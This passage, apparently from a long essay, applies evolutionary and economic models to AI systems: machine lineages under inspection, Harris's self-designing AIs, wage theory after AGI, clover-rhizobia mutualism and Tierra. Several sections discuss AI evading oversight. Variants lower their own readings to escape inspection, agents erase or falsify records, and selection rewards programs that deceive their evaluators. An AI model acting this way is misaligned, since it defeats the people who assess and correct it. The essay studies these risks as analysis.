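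Their buyers never scrap a machine that might be ideal, but an inspector could. Suppose readings have errors of up to 0.1, and an inspector scraps the offspring of any machine whose reading falls in the top tenth of readings from ideal machines. Ideal machines lose 10% of their offspring. The 1.01 variant loses about 15%, so for every 0.90 copies that an ideal machine keeps, the variant keeps about 0.86. The penalty now shrinks in proportion to the deviation, as the advantage does, but it is several times larger.

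This would waste many good machines, and the ideal machines would each have to make somewhat more than one copy to maintain their numbers. But that loss might be small compared with the benefit of keeping the economy alive. A competitive market would not reject these machines on its own. In the efficient economy, everyone knows that a machine with a high but possible reading is almost certainly fine, so a buyer who refused it would be turning down a bargain. The inspector would have to be a regulator, or an owner large enough to care about the whole stock of machines.

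Inspection of this kind also selects for any variant that could lower its own reading, because that variant would escape. This is the problem of antibiotic resistance that HUN-REN described.

Recall would also let people bring back an ideal machine. People in the formal model can't modify the machines' software, and once the greedy machines have taken over, nobody has an ideal one left. An owner who had kept a copy would do extremely well, because electricity would cost nothing and people would have no goods, though it would be difficult to convince buyers that the copy's offspring were also ideal. AI developers can keep the weights of earlier AI models, so in this respect the formal model is clearly too pessimistic about present conditions.

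Each firm in the model is also a price-taker, too small to affect any price. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that AI could instead produce a few very large firms, because a firm can copy what one agent learns to all its other agents. A firm that owned most of the machines would bear most of the loss from greedy ones, so it would have a reason to pay for inspection. It would also have more power over its customers. The owners of electricity could refuse to supply machines that delivered no goods, but only if they acted together.

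Cowen proposed three changes of his own on Marginal Revolution. One was to drop constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling both the machines and the electricity doubles the output. Rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, which would slow the growth in hardware. But if costs rose equally for every lineage, they wouldn't change which lineage gained on the others.

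Another was to let people offer contracts, since the only strategy he saw for them in the draft was to destroy any mutant machine they detected. In theory, a contract that lets an AI keep the gains from good work can produce the best possible result if the AI doesn't mind risk. The machines in this model follow a fixed rule and don't want anything, so they could not respond to such an offer. A contract could affect only which of them got copied. It might do much more with an AI that planned ahead, but such an AI could also plan around it.

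Cowen also suggested that mutant machines might reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. The owners of those other machines would then have a reason to fight back, but this would protect people only as long as the owners won.

Hadfield and Koh argue that the most advanced models are opaque because nobody fully understands how a large neural network turns its training into behaviour, and because companies keep the training secret. Universities and government laboratories can't afford to rebuild a leading model in order to study it. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering AI agents to an accountable owner, keeping records of what agents have done, and licensing them for particular kinds of work. These are roughly the institutions that Ely and Szentes's economy lacks. The records would need protection, because agents might be able to erase or falsify them.

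The effects of transparency also depend on who has it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports simulations of programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Programs that earned more became more common. With full transparency and a set of eight programs, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in complete cooperation. But the programs were cooperating with one another, and if AI systems could read each other while people could not read them, the gains from transparency might all go to the AI systems.

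### AIs that design their successors

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines copy themselves exactly, apart from rare errors, but an AI that wrote its successor's code could change almost everything in one generation. Harris (2026) tries to rebuild the mathematics of evolution for this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

Harris imagines a tree of AI programs that branches forever. Each program proposes successors, which may propose their own, and no line ever returns to an earlier program, whereas in biology later mutations can reverse earlier ones. The programs determine what successors appear, but people decide how much computing power each one gets, and that amount is its fitness. The model therefore builds in Cowen's first request, since people can give more computing power to the programs that please them.

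A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program P leaves three successors, and all its later descendants leave one each. Program Q leaves half a successor on average, but its later descendants leave 1.2 each. After one generation P's line is six times as large as Q's. After eleven generations Q's line is larger, and from then on P's share shrinks towards zero.

Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's line of descent multiplies per generation in the long run. If *Z*(*s*) is the number of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the limit of the *s*-th root of *Z*(*s*) as *s* grows. It is 1 for P and 1.2 for Q. The limit does not always exist, for instance when good and bad periods alternate and each lasts far longer than all the earlier ones together. Harris then uses upper and lower limits.

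A child's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the parent's exponent already includes the prospects of its best descendants. Evolution in this model therefore works by eliminating branches. If all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent drops below the original ancestor's eventually loses its whole share, however well it is doing now.

This leaves some room for kindness. A system that gave up growth now to build a reputation for honesty could win later, if the reputation brought extra business to its own descendants and not to everyone's. Its lineage would first have to survive the period of slower growth. Harris treats a lineage's size as a quantity that can shrink to any fraction and still recover, but in a data centre with 1,000 places, a lineage entitled to a tenth of a place may have died out.

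### When fitness rises, and whether people benefit

With enough mutation, evolution may not make AIs fitter. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that without mutation, average fitness rises whenever individuals differ in fitness. But with mutation, a very fit type whose offspring are nearly all defective can lose to a less fit type whose offspring are nearly all sound. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest" and have seen it in viruses.

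Self-designing AIs are even further from Fisher's conditions. If each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation and can approach zero. Selection can't prevent this, because there is nothing better to select. An intelligent program might design a worse successor by mistake or, as Harris notes, because a temporary loss of fitness might be a step towards later success.

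He proves that average fitness does converge to the highest reachable level under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance, η (the Greek letter eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself that can only go on copying itself unchanged. The second condition is called *η-locking*. Once a program gets close to the maximum, its locked copies preserve that fitness, while unlocked lines lose at least a fraction η of their offspring to locking in every generation, so in the long run the best locked copies outgrow everything else.

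Under a weaker condition, where every program merely has a chance η of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can go up and down forever. Harris can guarantee only that its long-run geometric average won't fall below η times the maximum, which is a tenth of the maximum when η is 0.1. Locking can also fail to remove bad programs if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so fit that its offspring, most of them useless, swamp the archive, and this can happen repeatedly.

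Whether the AIs are good for people depends on how useful the fittest programs are. Harris assumes that a program's fitness gives some indication of its usefulness, and shows that, under locking, expected usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness. This requires the expected usefulness at each level of fitness to vary smoothly with fitness and stay within limits. People would do well if the programs that win the most computing power were excellent doctors, but the winners could instead be the programs that best hold people's attention.

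Even in the good case, expected harm can stay enormous if one bad program can do unlimited damage. The share of such programs may shrink towards zero, but a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe can outweigh everything else. Convergence describes nearly all the programs, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by one of the rest.

Harris then models the mistake that Cowen's first request invites, in which evaluators give computing power partly for a program's real capability and partly for the impression it makes by deceiving them. The two contributions add up, and a program can have any mixture of them. Under locking and limited fitness, evolution pushes both contributions to their maximum.

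For example, capability might contribute up to 1.5 successors and deception up to 0.5. A program could then reach two successors only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible, and the best honest program would leave 1.5. Lineages A and B in the report's first table have these same numbers, so the honest program would fall behind at the same rate as B did, despite being equally capable. A smaller reward for deception would only slow this.

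The result depends on deception making a program more successful. If evaluators caught deception often enough and cut off the deceivers' computing power, programs that didn't try to deceive people would do best. Harris also treats deception and usefulness as independent, which rules out the possibility that deception uses up effort a program could have spent on real work. His result therefore shows that selecting for useful systems won't remove deception by itself, even when usefulness contributes much more to success, but not that deceptive AI is inevitable.

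As a remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective, automated tests instead of human judgment. This takes away one reason for programs to deceive people, since charm won't help them pass a test that only checks whether an answer is correct. Harris concedes that programs might still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Automated tests also leave out anything people don't yet know how to measure, which may include much of the good an AI could do for people. Removing human judgment may therefore also take away one reason for programs to benefit people.

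Harris acknowledges simplifying his model. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or merge their code, and the AIs and people don't respond to each other's actions. This last simplification matters for the argument about domestication, because the model's evaluators never change what they reward, whereas a breeder who gets a vicious dog changes the breeding plan.

AI systems in both models also lose nothing by making people worse off. People supply electricity in one model and allocate computing power in the other, and they keep doing so no matter how badly the AI systems treat them.

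## Economic theory: could people still earn their upkeep?

In Ely and Szentes's model economy, people lose everything because the machines stop making goods for them. Most economists who write about AI assume instead that machines will keep working for their owners, and ask whether anyone would still pay a person to work once a machine could do every job better.

The best-known argument that people could still earn their upkeep is *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo worked out two centuries ago for trade between countries. The theorem is sound, but it implies less than its supporters sometimes suggest.

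### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose a person can hold 4 medical appointments or draw up 1 circuit design in a day, and an AI instance can hold 20 appointments or draw up 40 designs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two designs for every appointment it holds, while the person gives up only a quarter of a design. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in medicine.

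If they trade at one design per appointment, the person holds 4 appointments and receives 4 designs, instead of the 1 that a day of designing would have produced. The AI's owner hands over 4 designs, but would have lost 8 if the AI had held those appointments itself. Any rate between a quarter of a design and two designs per appointment leaves both sides better off.

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this reasoning to a future in which AI beats people at every task. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the human works as the doctor and the AI as the engineer, they produce $2,200 together. Using the AI as the doctor would mean losing $2,000 of engineering, so the human keeps the job despite producing only a fifth of what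 the AI would.

This works because the AI faces a limit that the doctor doesn't. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint and suggests compute as the limit, since human brains don't run on chips. For the argument to hold, compute must be limited by something people don't also need, and he thinks it may well be. He notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so he concludes that something other than energy must be holding compute back. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that this might not last.

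Smith goes too far when he claims that no amount of compute could undo the argument. He reasons that a richer society will keep finding more valuable things for AI to do, so its time will keep becoming more valuable. But in his example, if the doctor has nothing else to do, he keeps the job only while the compute could earn more than $800 an hour elsewhere. Below $800, the $1,000 the AI would earn in the clinic exceeds the doctor's $200 plus whatever the AI would earn elsewhere. As compute grows, the most valuable engineering gets done first, so each additional chip can add less than the last even while the total value of AI's work rises.

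### The ceiling on wages

Ricardo's theorem guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but a person's gain may be too small to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same objection to economists' use of the theorem, which doesn't predict wages or the number of jobs.

Suppose a person does 10 tasks a day, and AI can do the same tasks for $10 each. No employer will pay the person more than $100 a day. If the cost of AI halves every year, this maximum falls to $50 after one year, $25 after two and $6.25 after four. It drops below $5 after about 4.3 years. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, the person can then no longer live on their wages, even though they still have a comparative advantage in something and an employer would still pay them $4 a day.

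That example assumes that the price of food and shelter stays at $5. If AI can do everything more cheaply, including farming and building, upkeep should get cheaper too. Suppose the AI in the earlier example becomes twice as good at both medicine and engineering. It still gives up two designs for each appointment, so the person can still get up to 8 designs for a day's work.

Uniform progress in AI therefore doesn't reduce what people can earn, measured in things AI makes. Wages fall below upkeep if AI improves faster at the work people sell than at making what they need, or if upkeep includes something AI can't make more of, such as land. Much of the disagreement among economists is about how much the second possibility matters.

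### Restrepo: paid for the compute you save

The most careful optimistic model is by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) mainly assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and that compute then keeps growing without limit. By AGI, he means that a finite amount of compute can do any useful work that people do. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both compute and labour doubles output.

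He divides work into two kinds. Growth can't continue without *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure. It can continue without more *supplementary* work, which might include the arts and hospitality. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, because an economy can't keep growing if an essential part of it depends on a fixed number of people. In the simple case where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

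*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, compute and people might multiply each other's output, but now they simply add up.

A worker's wage is *A*, the yearly output of one unit of compute, times the number of units needed to replace that worker. If replacing a nurse takes 1,000 units, and each unit produces $40 of output a year, the nurse earns $40,000. That wage stays the same however much compute the economy has. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this formula gives, because employers would otherwise switch to AI.

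Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even at the higher figure, ten billion brains would perform less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that total. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world.

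Yet total wages in this model are never lower than they were before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of people who move to a zone without AI and work as people did before AGI. They would produce as much as people did then, so if the outside economy paid them less than that, moving them into the zone would raise total output. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so it can't be paying them less.

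The zone needs land, however, and if its members have to outbid AI companies for fields and electricity, they may not be able to live as their grandparents did. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails once another scarce resource matters, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. The proof also covers only total wages, so a particular worker can still lose badly. If AI suddenly learns the last task that only a profession's workers could do, pay in that profession drops immediately.

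On the other hand, his assumption that enough compute can replace anybody is open to doubt. Some customers may simply want a person, though he argues that a tireless superhuman therapist would make up for lacking the human touch. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises this "relational sector" as a candidate for lasting scarcity. If rich people insisted on human waiters, waiters' pay could rise along with the incomes of the rich, and the cost of compute would not limit it. The customers would still need to be people with money, or AI systems that cared about having a human waiter.

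Restrepo's chapter doesn't seem to change many minds. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin gave their opinions before and after reading it in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast. Benzell put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70% before and 71% after. Fradkin was agnostic both times.

### Barnett: what happens when land is fixed

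Matthew Barnett drops the assumption that protects wages in Restrepo's proof. As Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, sets it out for the research group Epoch AI, output depends on labour *L*, capital *K* such as factories and railways, and land *W*, which nobody can make:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *aY*/*L*. AGI counts as labour, so building more of it raises *L* and leaves each additional worker, human or not, with less capital and land to work with.

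With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land (invented but not unrealistic values), wages fall by about 94% if AGI multiplies the labour supply by a thousand and everything else stays the same. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling *A* would then return them to their original level.

The outcome depends on whether technology improves fast enough to make up for the shortage of land. Barnett thinks it might for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI lowers wages.

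In the past, starvation put a floor under wages. When pay fell too low, workers died, labour became scarce and pay recovered. AI systems would remove that floor, because they could keep multiplying at any wage that covered their electricity, even one too low to feed a person.

Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The land argument alone gives little support to the first figure. With the exponents I made up, even a thousandfold expansion only halves wages if capital keeps up. The near-term danger comes mostly from AI multiplying faster than factories and power lines, and Barnett points out that AI would also help build those. Wages would fall further if land had a larger exponent or if other inputs substituted poorly for it.

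Forecasts for the next few years put wages far above subsistence. In the extreme case of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI leaves wages in cognitive occupations 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would have been without it, and makes wages in other occupations grow faster. That would be a big loss for an accountant, but the scenario is a poor guide to a world where machines can also do all the physical work.

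Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith's argument fails if energy is what limits AI, because people need energy too. He concedes that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until most people couldn't afford food. He compares this to farms along the Colorado River, which use so much water that nearby households sometimes run short, and to cash crops in nineteenth-century India, which historians think worsened a famine that killed millions. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that the real economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy, and he called for some kind of legal limit on data centres.

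Suppose an acre of farmland feeds one person for a year, and a data centre's owner would pay $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The food from that acre has to sell for at least $20,000, or the farmer will switch to panels. Someone who earns $15,000 a year goes hungry, even if AI has made clothes, medicine and entertainment nearly free. The acre's owner can still eat the food or take the $20,000.

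### What happened to working horses

Most economists dislike comparisons between workers and horses, partly because earlier predictions based on them were wrong. *Learning more from horse employment history* argues that the horse's history explains both the fear behind those predictions and why they failed.

For centuries, new machines were good for horses. A horse could pull about fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, but demand for horses held up because people shipped far more goods. Railways then replaced the long-distance coaches. Of the twenty-nine coaches that ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, only one was left by 1833. But railway passengers and freight had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

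The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually replace horses at nearly everything. Early tractors were huge and couldn't work between rows of growing crops, but tractors improved bit by bit. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms reached 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, while tractors' share of farms' pulling power rose from 11% in 1920 to about 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

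Horses lost their jobs to machines even though they had a comparative advantage in some work. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. By ploughing an acre, it frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's feed and stabling for a day, the farmer does better without the horse. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, noted that there was always a wage at which England's 3.25 million working horses of 1901 could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

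The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, as tractors reduced the demand for it. Cheaper hay slowed the decline of horses but didn't stop it, probably because a horse also needs a stable and a lot of the farmer's time, neither of which tractors made cheaper. As in the wage example, cheaper goods help only if they make up enough of the cost of upkeep.

The comparison with horses fails because people can own property. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, and of only 5 million in 1960. The horses owned none of this land. If they had, they could have rented it to wheat farmers and lived on the income without working.

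Horses also could not vote, sue or decide whether to have foals. People lobbied on their behalf, and the Horse Association of America blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies in the 1920s. But owners could still sell their horses for dog food. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reported that slaughter for animal food accounted for 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940 and nearly half in 1956.

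The story of the horses also ends better than people usually say. By 1999 the United States again had about 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all of them for recreation. They were no longer useful for work, but rich people liked having them around. However, these were the horses that people chose to breed, and their owners decided how they lived.

### Living without wages

A person who earns no wages can still live on income from property. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that full automation would make most people much better off even as it destroyed their wages, because they also have investment income. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all labour, so they have an interest in believing this, but the economics is still reasonable. In the example where labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages halve but the rent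 on land rises about 500-fold. Restrepo similarly notes in a footnote that even if land is scarce, wages and land rents together still rise.

That is little comfort to people who own no land or shares. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise argues that people need a claim on what AI produces that doesn't depend wholly on having a job. It also notes that whoever controls a step the law requires can keep charging for it after the work itself has become cheap. If the law required a human signature on every new power station, people could charge for signing. Ely and Szentes's economy is a warning, though, because its people own all the electricity and earn nothing from it.

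Property rights also need someone to enforce them. Today the police and the courts consist of people, who mostly expect to keep needing that protection themselves. Pensioners, for example, no longer work or fight, but they keep their houses and collect their pensions, partly because they vote and partly because everyone else hopes to grow old. An AI system wouldn't have that last reason to protect people's property, because it will never be an old person itself.

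A majority of voters could protect people more directly by taxing AI's owners, reserving farmland for food or capping the electricity that data centres use. But governments have always needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from robots would have less reason to listen to voters. Smith thinks it unlikely that a few owners with robot armies would let everyone else starve, because societies don't seem to allow this sort of thing. Barnett is less sure, and doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

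People might also survive because AI systems, or the people who own them, want them to. Keeping people alive now takes a large share of the available resources, because crops capture sunlight very inefficiently and farming already takes up more than a third of the world's land. That share could become tiny if food came from somewhere other than fields, or if the machines expanded into space. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use less than a terawatt, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

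Needing little to stay alive makes it easier for anyone already inclined to be generous to support people, but it doesn't protect people by itself. An owner who wants every acre for solar panels won't spare one just because losing it would make little difference.

### Would rivals outgrow the generous?

Owners who reinvest everything should see their fortunes grow faster than owners who spend money on people. This is premise 4 applied to fortunes instead of AI lineages. Whether the generous owners dwindle depends on how the cost of supporting people changes as the economy grows.

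Imagine two owners, each with $100 billion of chips and power stations that earn 10% a year. One reinvests all the earnings. The other spends $1 billion on people in the first year and then follows one of three rules:

| The generous owner's spending | Share of the two fortunes after 100 years | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion every year | 47% | Stays at 47% |
| 1% of the fortune every year | 29% | Shrinks towards zero |
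| $1 billion, rising 10% a year | 8% | The money runs out after 110 years |

In the first case, the generous owner falls a little behind early on, but the spending soon becomes tiny compared with the fortune. The gap then stops widening, and selection against generosity almost disappears. The second owner's share keeps shrinking, as lineage B's did, but the people do very well, because the owner spends about 5,000 times as much on them in the hundredth year as in the first.

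The third case is the dangerous one, and it would arise if the price of land and energy rose as fast as the economy grew. The danger applies just as much to people living on savings. Even someone who has saved a hundred years' worth of expenses will eventually run out of money if the cost of upkeep rises as fast as the savings grow. Owning land is safer than owning shares in this case, because the value of land rises along with the price of food.

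The first case can't last forever, because it needs the economy to keep growing. Once growth stops, a fixed cost remains a fixed fraction of income, and a rival without that cost gains a little in every round. If the fraction is small enough, the rival may take a very long time to pull far ahead. For example, an owner who gives up one ten-thousandth of each round's growth takes about 7,000 rounds to fall to half the size of a rival that started out equal.

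Real fortunes don't compound this steadily. Buying luxuries slows the growth of a fortune just as feeding people does, yet the thriftiest families of the Middle Ages don't own everything today. Heirs spend the money, quarrel and die, and governments tax them. A company run by AI might have no heirs and no desire for luxuries, so the arithmetic could fit it better than it fits human families.

A tax on every owner would remove the advantage of being stingy, but it would have to apply worldwide, like Bostrom's global policy. A tax on land would be harder to escape than one on chips, because owners can't move land abroad.

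## Evolution experiments with living partners and self-copying programs

Economists can work out what a helper's services are worth, but their models don't show how the helper changes when those services matter less for many generations. Since 1989, researchers in Michigan have been running an experiment with clover and bacteria that comes close to testing this.

Legumes such as clover, peas and soybeans get much of their nitrogen from soil bacteria called *rhizobia*. The bacteria live in small lumps on the plant's roots, called nodules, where they *fix* nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds them carbon in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could have used to reproduce. A plant usually houses several strains at once, so a strain that fixes very little can live on a plant that other strains keep healthy,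 much as lineage A benefited from the clinic that lineage B paid for in the earlier example.

### Clover with free nitrogen

At the Kellogg Biological Station, researchers have fertilised one small plot in each of six pairs with nitrogen since 1989 and left the other unfertilised. For a 2015 study, Dylan Weese, Katy Heath, Bryn Dentinger and Jennifer Lau collected bacteria called rhizobia from both kinds of plot after more than twenty years of this treatment, and grew legumes with them in a greenhouse. Plants given bacteria from the fertilised plots grew 17 to 30% less than the others, according to the University of Illinois' *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*. The same families of bacteria lived in both kinds of plot, but those in the fertilised plots had evolved to be less useful to the plants.

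Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, returned to the site after 33 years of fertiliser. They mixed soil from the plots with water, added it to the pots of 288 clover seedlings and gave them no other nitrogen. After eight weeks, the plants with soil from fertilised plots had grown 55% less above ground.

Clover's main partner was about three times rarer in the fertilised soil, and where it was rare, fewer plants formed nodules. In the nodules that did form, a low-quality version of the genes for the partnership was more than 28 times as common. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to each change. The evidence for the effect of the worse genes is weaker, because in their combined analysis an effect that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time.

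Clover with plenty of nitrogen may stop punishing unhelpful bacteria and so let them spread, but nobody has shown this. Fertiliser also leaves the plots with less light and fewer legumes, as GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* points out, and bacteria that seldom meet clover gain little from helping it. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes mathematical models in which soil nitrogen makes almost no difference as long as plants keep punishing poor strains, and a field study in which different ways of managing crops had little effect on the partnership. Lau told LTER, a network of long-term ecological research sites, that she didn't know whether the bacteria would become helpful again if the fertilising stopped.

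The experiment is also an awkward guide to what happens when AI stops needing people, because the roles are reversed. People correspond to the clover, since they house and power the AI systems and get services in return. But fertiliser made the clover need the bacteria less, while bacteria in a nodule still needed the clover's carbon.

So the experiment bears more on premise 5 than on premise 6. It suggests that AI systems could become worse helpers without becoming more independent, if people had less reason to care which system served them well. A firm would be in the clover's position if it had so much cheap AI that it no longer checked which system had done the work.

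### Punishment in soybeans

Legumes can't reliably recognise a bad strain and keep it out. In 2003 a team in California and Edinburgh tested whether soybeans punish bad strains once they are inside.

The team used a single, normally helpful strain and controlled whether it could help. Some of the bacteria got ordinary air, and the rest got a mixture of argon and oxygen with only a trace of nitrogen, which cut their nitrogen fixing to about 1% of normal. The researchers did this to whole plants for about three months, to half of a plant's roots for five weeks, and to single nodules for ten days. Each time, the bacteria deprived of nitrogen ended up roughly half as numerous as those in ordinary air. The plants seem to have kept their numbers down by restricting oxygen, because within two days there was less of it inside the nodules that weren't fixing nitrogen.

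Here a plant with no brain targets its punishment, and a penalty of one half is large. In the data-centre example, it would cut lineage A from two successors per instance to one, while B would still have one and a half, so B would take over. B could win even if the punishment were unreliable. If it hit only a fraction *q* of A's instances, A would leave 2 − *q* successors per instance on average, so B would win as long as *q* was more than a half.

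But the plant cuts off oxygen to a whole nodule, and sometimes two strains share one. This hurts both strains, so the one that does no work keeps its advantage over the other. People would face the same problem with an AI product built from several models by different developers. A customer who cancels the subscription penalizes all the models equally, including those that worked well.

The result also may not fully carry over to real cheats. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* reports a test in which soybeans received both a normal strain and a mutant that couldn't fix nitrogen. Judging by how many bacteria in the nodules were still alive, the plants didn't punish the mutant at all. One possible reason is that a strain that inherently fixes less nitrogen can use the energy it saves to grow, whereas bacteria that have only run out of nitrogen gas may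 not get the same benefit. If so, the 2003 experiment understated how much bacteria gain by cheating.

Peas do punish weak strains of bacteria. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) divided the roots of single plants between different bacteria and showed that a plant treats each nodule according to how it compares with the others across the whole root system.

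Judging strains against each other in this way works well while at least one strain is good, but it offers much less protection if they all get worse together. Customers also tend to judge an AI model against the other models on sale, so they might never punish a fault that all the models share, such as flattery.

### Partners inherited from parents

A host has less need to punish its partner if the partner can multiply only through the host's offspring. Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, tested this with algae that live inside jellyfish and usually reach them through seawater. The algae could pass only from parent jellyfish to offspring in one treatment, and had to spread by infecting new hosts in the other.

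The infectious algae became almost parasitic. They multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left it in greater numbers, while their hosts grew and reproduced less. Both sets of algae lived in the same kind of host, so the difference came from how they reached the next host. But doing more harm also reduced the algae's own success, which may be why infectious algae in the sea are mostly still good partners.

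The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks people and AI could be tied together in the way that the inherited algae were. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) starts from cases in which two organisms merged into one. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They now pass from mother to child and cannot survive any other way, so they do well only if we do.

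In Rainey's scheme, the law would require everyone to carry a personal AI device and copy its contents onto a device for each of their children. Parents already do some of this when they hand down a phone with their apps on it. If the rule held for long enough, a family and its AI would reproduce together, and natural selection would favour the combinations that did best. People and AI would grow more dependent on each other until nobody had to enforce the rule.

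He supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. The experimenters put a mixture of both into each of 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded the 30 mixtures furthest from an equal balance and used each of the other 30 to start two new wells. Green bacteria grew faster, and they took over every well when the experimenters chose wells at random. When the experimenters chose by balance, both strains were still living together after 35 rounds, which showed that selection on the pair had overcome selection on the individual strains.

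It took strong selection, though, with the experimenters discarding half of all the pairs every two days. It is hard to imagine a tolerable society in which a family's choice of AI had that much effect on how many children it had. AI systems also change much faster than families do. Lo and Zhao estimate that an AI lineage would go through 25 to 100 generations in one human generation of roughly 25 years, and any of those AI generations could pick up traits that help it spread in other ways.

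The scheme therefore depends on AI not spreading in other ways. Rainey makes this point about the microbes in our guts, which would evolve as one unit with us only if babies got them strictly from their mothers and picked up no others later. Today's AI doesn't meet this condition, because the same chatbot serves millions of unrelated people and its developer decides what to copy into the next version. If the chatbot helped one family flourish and have many children, its developer would probably never know. Because the chatbot spreads between strangers, as the infectious algae did, something else has to keep it helpful, such as customers' ability to leave.

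Rainey (2026) returns to the question in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, written after the rise of large language models. He treats current models as systems that last and get updated without reproducing, using "reproducing" more strictly than Lo and Zhao do. Such systems might change how people evolve, but they wouldn't form a joint individual with us. If AI lineages began to reproduce by themselves, he expects that their interests could diverge from ours and that people would need some form of policing or punishment to maintain the partnership, as in the soybean example.

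He also suggests a version without families. A company might store its routines and know-how in an AI system, then copy that system into new offices that hire new staff. Offices that did well would be copied again, and they would tend to hire and keep people who went along with the AI's decisions. This seems much more likely than the device law, and worse for people, because employees, unlike mitochondria, can be replaced by other applicants.

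Even a true merger might not be desirable. Mitochondria gave up most of their genes and work under the control of the cell's nucleus, and Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role". The AI would need people, who would survive but have very little say in how they lived.

### Parasites in Tierra

Müller and colleagues claim that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation ..." (quoted in the blog post *Evolving AI*, 2026). The simplest systems available are self-copying computer programs, and the best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991.

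Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. He put it in a block of memory that held 60,000 instructions and allowed random errors in the code. Each program got a share of the processor's time. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, usually starting with the oldest. Ray set no task and rewarded nothing, so this was a very pure form of open selection.

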